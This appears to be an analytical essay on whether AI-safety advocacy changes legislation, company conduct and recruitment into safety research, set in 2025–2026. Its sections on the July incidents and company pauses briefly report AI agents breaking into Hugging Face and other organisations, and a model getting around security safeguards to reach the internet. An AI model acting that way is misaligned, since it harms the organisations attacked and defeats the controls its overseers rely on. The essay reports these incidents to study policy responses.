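Leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on extinction risk. The statement didn't ask for a particular law, so its effect can't be judged by whether one followed, but it gave later campaigners something to cite. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which the group asks British lawmakers to sign, begins by saying that Nobel laureates and company heads had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

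Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November and set up what is now the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The statement may have contributed to these decisions, but the timing is weak evidence that it did, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months before the statement and ministers were already seeking a leading role for Britain in AI.

In its October 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Legislators have since introduced bills with a similar aim, but none has become law. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed one in Britain in September 2026. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced companion bills that were still in committee after the November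 elections, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026).

### Briefing legislators one at a time

ControlAI has the most detailed record of any campaign aimed at legislators. It began contacting British politicians in December 2024, with no contacts and about three staff on the task. By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed its statement, which calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security and asks for binding regulation. The figures come from lgonza's post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, whose two writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI. Nearly half of the previously uncommitted politicians who took a meeting later signed.

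The post ranks ControlAI at or near the top of nine British campaigns for speed of recruitment, but that ranking depends on whether one counts only MPs. Of ControlAI's 125 signatories, 32 sat in devolved legislatures and about half of the other 93 sat in the House of Lords. That leaves around 46 MPs in sixteen months, or about three a month. The People's Pledge, which campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on leaving the European Union, recruited 87 MPs in a year, or about seven a month, but it had the advantage of a popular cause and well-connected leaders from the start.

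ControlAI also says in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that support began to spread by itself once it had 40 or 50 supporters. The published totals show no such acceleration in 2026. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* gives more than 110 supporters after little more than a year, lgonza gives 125 in May, and Fortune (2026) reported "more than 125" on 30 July.

Personal persuasion seems to have done much more than pressure from constituents. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians over 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that the emails alone produced between five and ten signatures, or at most one per thousand emails. The emails may also have made it easier to get meetings, which this estimate would not include.

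Signatures from politicians do not by themselves change the law. In March 2026, Sobel and other MPs tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it when lgonza wrote the post. Most signatories are backbenchers, while AI companies mainly lobby ministers. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

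In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's ban and to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government rejected the bill. On 30 November, however, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point and that he wanted a G20 accord in 2027 to keep humans in control of it. Within three months, he had adopted a softer version of one of the lawmakers' two requests.

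Burnham gave other reasons for the change. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he cited a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He also cited a recent AI-assisted attack on the government department that pays benefits. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. He does not credit the lawmakers' letter in either account, but this is only weak evidence that their letter had no effect, because a prime minister has reason to prefer citing government scientists to citing a pressure group. Earlier campaigning may also have contributed indirectly, if public concern in 2023 helped to create the institute whose letter he cited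 three years later.

### State laws and a voluntary accord

American states have gone further than Congress or Westminster. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers of the largest models liable for certain catastrophic harms. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. A year later Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed and which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Public concern may have kept the issue on the agenda after the veto, but the companies' objections seem to have had a large influence on what became law.

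New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after obtaining changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, and California added more AI laws in September. Disclosure laws can help regulators notice a danger, but they don't stop a company from building a dangerous system, so passing them is only a partial success if the goal is to lower existential risk.

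The main federal result was an unenforceable White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, signed on 29 September 2026 by President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. On the same day Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, and three days earlier he had said that the United States would not be putting on the brakes. Earlier that month, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Some political pressure probably contributed to the accord, since a president who wanted no restraint at all had little other reason to sign. But companies that may face binding rules also have an interest in offering voluntary ones.

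AI legislation in Congress stalled before the elections. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators had a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, wrote that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the elections.

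### The July incidents as a rival explanation

Many of these events came after July 2026, when the public learned that AI agents had broken into organisations' systems. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

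These disclosures could explain much of the political activity that followed, including Sobel's bill, the Senate draft and the White House accord. Once an AI system had attacked a company, politicians and voters did not need campaigners to tell them it was possible. Message tests that year suggested that voters found an account of the Hugging Face attack persuasive.

The incidents can't explain political action that came before them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act seven months earlier, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 ten days before Hugging Face's disclosure. The 125 signatures in Britain and the shutdown amendment also predate July. Other possible causes are public concern, persuasive briefings, company lobbying and the example of other states, which are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. Anthropic, for instance, has endorsed SB 53 and lobbied for regulation. Its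 draft federal bill borrows language from California's recent laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), and would override some state rules. A company can therefore help a safety law pass while limiting how far it goes.

### What voters were angry about

The American elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, are the best evidence so far of electoral pressure over AI. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reported an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reported that two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

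Some politicians had changed their positions before the vote. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres, but some permits still went through, and he lost the election.

But Abbott gave way on data centres, which people can oppose without worrying about extinction. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed having data centres built in their communities. Asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed general distrust of AI or the industry, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Voters also ranked the economy and corruption above data centres.

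A politician can satisfy these voters by restricting construction without regulating the models. Still, the voters have elected people who may do more. Wiener will enter Congress, as will Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost his primary after a rival network funded by the industry spent heavily against him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties have started a House caucus on AI safety. Any binding law will usually need 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts more hearings and investigations but says many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections.

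### How to tell the causes apart

Legislators' own accounts are the most direct evidence, as they were for the freeze. They are more reliable if recorded before the outcome was known, because politicians looking back tend to say the facts convinced them, while campaigners tend to credit the campaign. Private notes, early drafts and meeting records are harder to adjust afterwards. McFarlane's account of the White House's fears is credible partly because he was admitting that his opponents had worried him.

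California's legislators normally have to introduce bills by February, so comparing drafts of the September 2026 laws from before and after July would show which provisions lawmakers already wanted and which they added once the break-ins were public. If they added all the stronger provisions in August, the incidents would seem more likely to be the cause.

Comparing states could separate the effect of campaigning from that of national news. Suppose campaigners briefed legislators in ten states but not in ten similar ones. By the end of June, four of the briefed states and two of the others have passed safety laws. A year later the totals are nine and seven. News of the break-ins reached all twenty states, so it might explain why five more states in each group passed laws, but not the earlier gap of two. If the totals had instead been nine and four, the briefings would seem to have made legislators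 quicker to act on the news. The campaigners would have to choose the states at random, since they would otherwise start where they already had allies. Researchers would also need to check how much companies had lobbied in each state.

An incident and a campaign can both be necessary for a change in policy. Sobel had already worked with ControlAI on the shutdown amendment before the July disclosures, and ControlAI had already given Downing Street a full draft bill. When superintelligence became a subject of political debate that autumn, he and his allies had both a proposal and a list of sympathetic colleagues. Kingdon's theory would predict something like this, and also that the advantage is temporary. By December the British government had not agreed to the ban.

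## Can AI researchers and their employers be persuaded to work differently?

Persuading the people who build AI could be quicker than passing a law, since a company can postpone a training run without sixty votes in the Senate. But the third premise of the argument holds only if researchers become concerned and their concern then changes what they or their employers build.

### Rules, rewards and motives

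In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017), Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, divides the ways of influencing AI researchers into two kinds. Extrinsic measures constrain researchers or change their incentives. For instance, a government can forbid certain designs, or a funder can pay for safer ones. Such measures generally assume that researchers don't want to choose the safer design, so someone has to monitor them and punish violations. Punishment is of little use against a catastrophe, because no fine could make up for the harm and there might be no survivors to enforce one.

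Intrinsic measures are meant to make researchers want to build safe systems. A field can develop a norm of taking safety seriously or a stigma against dangerous work. People who promote safety can also choose messengers whom researchers respect and frame safety in terms that appeal to researchers.

Baum thinks the success of a rule can depend on how researchers react to it. Dog owners mostly clean up after their dogs, although the authorities rarely enforce the law requiring it. By contrast, some people expect that a US constitutional ban on flag burning would lead to more of it, because burning a flag would become a protest against censorship. An AI safety rule could backfire in the same way if researchers saw it as an attack on their freedom of inquiry.

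Rewards can weaken motivation too. In a 1971 experiment that Baum cites, the psychologist Edward Deci had 24 students work on puzzles in three sessions and paid half of them for each solution in the second. Once the pay stopped, those students spent less free time on the puzzles than they had before it began, presumably because they came to see the puzzles as paid work. The sample was small, but Deci and two colleagues pooled 128 experiments in 1999 and found that expected rewards such as money generally reduced people's interest, while praise increased it. The economist Uri Gneezy gives the example of paying a child to learn to read, which might work at first but make the child less likely to read for pleasure later.

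Pay doesn't always have this effect. Among 1,491 Americans who volunteered to write fundraising messages, performance pay increased the time they spent writing and did not reduce their effort on an optional unpaid task. Still, if an AI company paid a bonus for every safety test passed, it might get more tests but have fewer people looking for dangers that no test covers.

There was little research on promoting safe AI, so Baum relied heavily on studies from other fields, such as conservation. In 2007 Wesley Schultz and colleagues told about 290 Californian households how their electricity use compared with their neighbours'. Heavy users cut back, but light users used more unless their message included a smiling face to show approval. Telling a careful AI company that its rivals do less safety work might likewise lead it to do less.

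In a 1992 experiment, women at a university pool signed a poster urging others to save water and were then asked about their own waste. They showered for about 220 seconds on average, compared with 300 for women who had done neither. Apparently, people who publicly urge others to do something feel uncomfortable if they don't do it themselves. This gives some reason to hope that researchers who sign a letter about AI risk will change their own work, but taking a shorter shower is far easier than leaving a well-paid project.

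### Interviews and surveys

In early 2022, Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers and presented them with the main arguments about AI risk. Most of them had published at leading machine-learning conferences. About 75% thought humanity would eventually build something like AGI. They were split on whether such a system might pursue the wrong goal and whether it would resist being switched off. Those who disagreed often said developers would solve these problems in the normal course of their work or catch them in testing.

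Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months later. Of those who replied, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work. At most, then, about three in ten of those who reported a lasting effect also reported doing something new. There was no control group, the answers were self-reported, and "something new" could mean only reading a paper. Still, few other studies of persuasion about AI have checked months later whether anyone acted.

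Gates and Collin Burns then asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate introductory texts and talks on AI safety. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field, such as a series of essays by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. They gave the lowest ratings to a long report on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. This fits Baum's advice about respected messengers, but the preferred pieces also differed in style and content, so we can't tell how much the messenger mattered. The researchers could also have liked a text without being persuaded by it.

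Larger surveys suggest that researchers became more supportive of safety work before most of the public had heard of it. AI Impacts asked researchers whether society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did. In 2016, 49% said yes, compared with 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, when 2,778 people took part. Nearly all of the rise came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Promotion aimed at researchers and the rapid progress in AI over those six years may each have contributed. Fewer than a quarter of the people invited replied to each survey, and those who worried about safety may have been more inclined to answer.

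In the 2025 survey of 111 experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Promotion could help if they were unconcerned because nobody had explained the arguments to them, as may have been the case. But people who are already worried also read more about safety, which would produce the same pattern. Gates's interviews are better evidence because Gates explained the arguments to people who had not sought them out. About half of those who replied reported no lasting effect.

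### Two scientists who stopped

Joseph Rotblat and Paul Berg both stopped work because they were worried about its consequences, but only Berg got his colleagues to stop too.

Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project to make sure that Germany would not be the only country with an atomic bomb. Late in 1944 James Chadwick, who led the British scientists there, told him that the Germans had given up on building one. Rotblat asked to leave, and on Christmas Eve he did. American security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed with Chadwick to tell his colleagues only that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. The other scientists therefore never heard his main reason for leaving, which applied equally to many of them.

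In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled why others had stayed. Some wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. His departure did not visibly slow the project. He had more influence later, when he helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War.

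Berg also began by acting alone. In 1971 he was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, another biologist, heard about the plan and phoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 new techniques were making this kind of work possible in many laboratories. Scientists at a conference that summer wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment until they could discuss the risks.

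Biologists seem to have complied. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, issued rules for its grant holders the following year. Berg's group had changed how a field worked. It is unknown whether they also prevented a disaster, since the harm they feared has not appeared, and the NIH later relaxed its rules.

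Berg could publish his concerns in a journal, whereas Rotblat was working on a secret wartime project. The biologists belonged to a small field, many depended on the same funder, and hardly any had companies racing to sell the results. Berg's group also asked them to give up only a few experiments for a few months, and nobody would fall behind because everyone would pause.

Having more colleagues on his side would not have been enough for Rotblat. In July 1945, 70 scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard, which urged President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first publishing surrender terms. Truman probably never saw it. Biologists could stop an experiment by not doing it, but Szilard's signatories had already helped build the bomb and had no say over its use. Employees of AI companies have some of the biologists'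 power, because they carry out the training runs. But their employers decide whether those runs go ahead, own the results, and compete with companies whose employees may not have stopped.

### Letters and resignations in 2026

The largest collective statement by AI developers so far is "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. It launched with signatures from 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324, including Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

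The signatories asked the American government to support international work on the technical tools and rules needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The commentator thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they wanted to prepare for future coordination. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague" and suggested that the signatories might have had the regulatory climate in mind, because export controls had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks.

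The letter shows that concern is widespread inside the companies, but it is weak evidence that the signers would give anything up. An employee risks little by signing a statement that her chief executive has also signed. The letter also came only twelve days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents, which makes it hard to credit the letter to earlier promotion of AI safety.

Jacob Coxon gave up more when he resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. Unlike Rotblat, he could explain his reasons in public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Coxon's resignation helped bring concern about AI safety into the mainstream. The publicity may have mattered more than the work Anthropic lost.

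The same week Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Three days later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps:

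1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step of its CEO's three-step plan, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Elon Musk also supported it but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes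 Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would do little if the main danger comes from systems that companies run internally, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

Amodei had worked on the risks of AI since at least 2016, when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, long before he called for a slowdown. He writes that a pause made little sense when campaigners called for one in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do.

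By this account, Amodei changed course because of events, after a well-known public campaign had failed to persuade him. But he may not be the best judge of what influenced him, and a decade of thinking about the risks may have prepared him to take the attack seriously. He argued that every leading AI company should act as if the attack had happened to it, which an executive who thought the risks far-fetched would probably not have said.

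The pauses at OpenAI also followed incidents. Axios reported that the company paused parts of its development of new models after the Hugging Face attack. In September it delayed training its most powerful models when one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Many companies would halt a system that had just broken out of its restrictions, even if no one there believed in existential risk, so these pauses are weak evidence of what persuasion alone can do.

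### Why a persuaded company may carry on

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not make its models safe enough. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic still thought AI could be dangerous, but it had decided that stopping while others carried on would achieve too little.

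A simple model helps to explain this. Two companies each choose whether to develop AI carefully or to race. The table gives invented scores for how well one company does in each case:

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

The company scores higher by racing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the term for the AI companies' position.

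Suppose promoting AI safety persuades the company's leaders to value being careful for its own sake, which adds a bonus to both scores in the first row. With a bonus of 0.5, racing still scores higher in both columns. With a bonus of 1.5, being careful scores higher if the rival is careful too (4.5 against 4), but not if the rival races (1.5 against 2). Only a bonus above 2 makes being careful the better choice whatever the rival does. The leaders could therefore become much more concerned without the company changing what it does.

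Altman seems to have been in the middle position. The day before Amodei's September essay, Bloomberg News reported that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down, but that he worried its competitors would not coordinate (Devor, *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*). A company in this position mainly needs to know what its rivals are doing, so outside evaluators might help more than another warning. Agreement is harder with more rivals. If five companies are each 90% likely to keep to a deal, independently of one another, the chance that all of them do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

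The table's scores also hold only if the winner benefits from winning the race. A company that expected a catastrophe would score racing much lower than 4, since its own staff would die along with everyone else. Promoting AI safety could change companies' conduct by convincing executives to expect a catastrophe. But if they also think a rival will build the dangerous system anyway, holding back achieves little for them. Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty about individual researchers in 2011.

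Competition law may prevent companies from agreeing to slow down, because a joint promise could look like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a promise would be legal, according to UA.News' Chinese-language article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Governments could solve this problem, but Trump rejected the slowdown. Alberto reported that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

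Competition for staff can favour safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Researchers persuaded to care about safety could thus influence companies they never worked for. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some applicants praise Anthropic's practices because they want the job. He also objects that Anthropic's success encourages rivals to copy its speed as well as its safety practices.

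### Anthropic's November delay

Anthropic's later decision to delay its next model is better evidence that a company will sometimes slow down by itself. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's security and alignment first. He said no incident had prompted the delay, but the Hugging Face attack had helped convince him that companies should slow down, so the decision was not independent of the summer's events.

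Anthropic was also moving staff from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work. Dozens of engineers had already moved, and more than 100 other people were in the process of moving, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, which would recover some of the lost time.

A six-week delay is a real setback if the race is as close as Amodei believes. In the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

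The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* is much more sceptical. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts, and the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. The delay wasn't new either, since Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in an October filing to investors, before it sold shares to the public. It released other models in the meantime. The blogger still believes Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But even a real delay doesn't show how much safer the next model will be.

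Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days on all leading companies, between four and six times as long as the one he has accepted voluntarily. Some of the gap may be caution about an untested rule, but it is also consistent with a company that would go slower if its rivals had to do the same.

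The other companies have begun to set dates for the internal controls they accepted in the White House accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that the signatories had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models. They would also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The accord remains voluntary, and a company could meet both dates without delaying any training runs.

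## Does promotion bring useful people into safety work?

Promotion can add to safety research even if no company slows down, because a student who hears the argument may become a safety researcher. The fourth premise holds only if promotion brings in people who would not have come anyway, the field has room for them, and they do useful work.

### From hearing the argument to doing the work

People who end up doing useful safety work usually hear the argument first, then study it, join a training programme and get a job. This took Marius Hobbhahn about eight years. In his first week at university in 2015, someone gave him a copy of *Superintelligence*. He studied cognitive science and computer science, started a doctorate in machine learning, and began safety research on the side in 2022 with a grant. In early 2023 he joined MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers,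 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. His is one of nine career stories in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026). Asya Bergal, who makes field-building grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), says she partly cherry-picked the stories.

Almost certainly, only a tiny share of the people who read or watch something about AI safety go on to take a course, though nobody seems to publish the figure. The SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million views, whereas BlueDot Impact, which grew out of reading groups in Cambridge in 2021, has trained about 7,000 people. Nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. That is about one in seven, though some of the 7,000 studied biosecurity and others have only just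 finished.

Training programmes are hard to get into. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's publications on hiring. People can apply to several, so the share who get a place in at least one is probably higher.

Most people who get into a training programme stay in the field, at least at MATS. It reports that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded organisations. Such figures depend on who answers the surveys. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) received replies from 72 people, 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes, and 78% of those who replied were doing alignment work. That is 56 of about 157 alumni, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, to 90%, if they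 had all stayed. A 2025 survey drew 123 replies, but *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that they came disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni. Less prestigious programmes probably place fewer of their participants in safety work.

What matters for existential risk is whether people do useful work once they have safety jobs, but programmes measure this least and mostly count placements. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (Khire, yix and colleagues, 2026) reports that the student group placed at least 15 members in AI safety roles in 2025–26, which it calls an outlier year. That count doesn't show how many of the 15 will do important research.

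### What people say drew them in

The largest surveys of how people entered the field come from Open Philanthropy. It surveyed 217 people in 2020 and 329 in 2023, all of whom were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. In 2023 it asked them to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. Bergal gives the results:

| Influence | Share naming it | People |
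|---|---|---|
| University groups | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 5% | 17 |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 4% | 12 |
| Toby Ord's writing | 4% | 12 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |

(Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It supplied many of the field's early recruits.)

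In all, 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation that Open Philanthropy was funding. That figure is probably too high for the field as a whole. Open Philanthropy found some of the respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, and people may have thought of its grantees first because it was asking the questions. The answers mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation, so we can't use them to judge whether *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recruited anyone in 2025.

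Even the modest percentages for individual writers may overstate their influence. People can remember a particular book more easily than twenty conversations with friends who took the subject seriously, though the conversations may have mattered more. People who are already drawn to a subject also look for books about it. And the survey left out everyone who read the same books and went into other work. The same problems apply to memorable videos.

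Neel Nanda, who now does safety research at Google DeepMind, begins his list of influences with a Harry Potter fan fiction by Yudkowsky that he read at 14. It may have been necessary, but it was far from enough, since years later he still expected to go into finance and found AI safety "kind of weird and vague". During his degree, a careers call with 80,000 Hours put him in touch with people working on safety, and a year of internships then persuaded him that it was a realistic job.

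Influence can also be double counted, because a publisher, a student group and a fellowship could each report the same researcher as its own success. If 329 people each give four answers, they produce 1,316 credits for 329 careers. Open Philanthropy also found in 2020 that different ways of asking what had been important produced different measures of influence.

A course's effect depends on what its participants would have done without it. BlueDot tried to estimate this for its 2022 alignment course, using participants' career plans from that year and a survey in 2024. By then, 123 graduates, or 37% of the cohort, were working roughly full-time on AI safety. Eighteen had been doing so before the course began. BlueDot estimated that 20 of the others would not have been in the field without the course, and that it had helped the remaining 85 find good opportunities sooner. These are BlueDot's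 estimates of its own effect, but they are much more informative than a count of alumni.

80,000 Hours makes a similar adjustment to BlueDot's total. It assumes that the courses made each of the nearly 1,000 alumni in safety jobs 10% more likely to be there, which is equivalent to about 100 careers. If the 2022 proportion held for all of these alumni, the figure would be about 160. Either figure is a good result for an organisation with seven staff, though far below the total number of alumni in safety jobs.

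Several of Bergal's interviewees had accepted the danger before anyone recruited them. Max Nadeau decided at school that human-level AI was coming in his lifetime but had no idea that anyone was working on the risks. Adam Kaufman thought superintelligence would be frightening but far off. Both credit the safety community at Harvard with leading them to careers in the field. Promotion may well have given them the idea, but they didn't act on it until they met people already working on safety. A campaign that persuades many people of the danger without telling them how to get involved could therefore recruit very few.

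### How big the field is

The most careful recent count is *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). McAleese found 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations through ordinary searches and an AI research tool, then checked them on their websites. He estimated each one's full-time-equivalent safety staff, which came to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers. The total of 1,100, compared with 400 in his 2022 estimate, implies growth of about 40% a year, though some of the increase may come from a more thorough search. The curve he fitted to the technical workforce since 2010 gives 21% a year.

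The count has both omissions and overcounts. One reader pointed out that it misses academics who work on safety outside safety organisations, as well as many Chinese institutes. Another, who worked at a centre that McAleese listed as having 25 people, thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

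In October 2026 Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact said in an interview that two to three thousand people were working full-time "on trying to make AI go well". He didn't explain how he got that number, and it may cover more kinds of work than McAleese's. The field has probably grown since 2025, but the two figures don't show that it doubled.

Promotion accounts for only part of the growth. 80,000 Hours says a few dozen people worked on AI safety full-time in 2017, and attributes the increase since then partly to field-building and partly to the public interest created by large language models. The field is also still tiny compared with the AI industry. Olson (2026) roughly estimates in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the AI companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

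### What limits it

The field does not lack applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical fellowships in 2026, about twice the number McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. If most of them want safety jobs, the field would have to roughly triple in a year to employ them.

AI safety is short of people to supervise junior researchers. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025. They said that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, and that an organisation can overwhelm itself by growing too fast, even when it has the money. Employers therefore wait for candidates who need little supervision, which leaves juniors with few places to learn to work independently.

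AI is making this worse. According to the interviewees, experienced engineers notice when an AI system has written badly designed code, but juniors often accept it, and someone has to rewrite it later. Organisations expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

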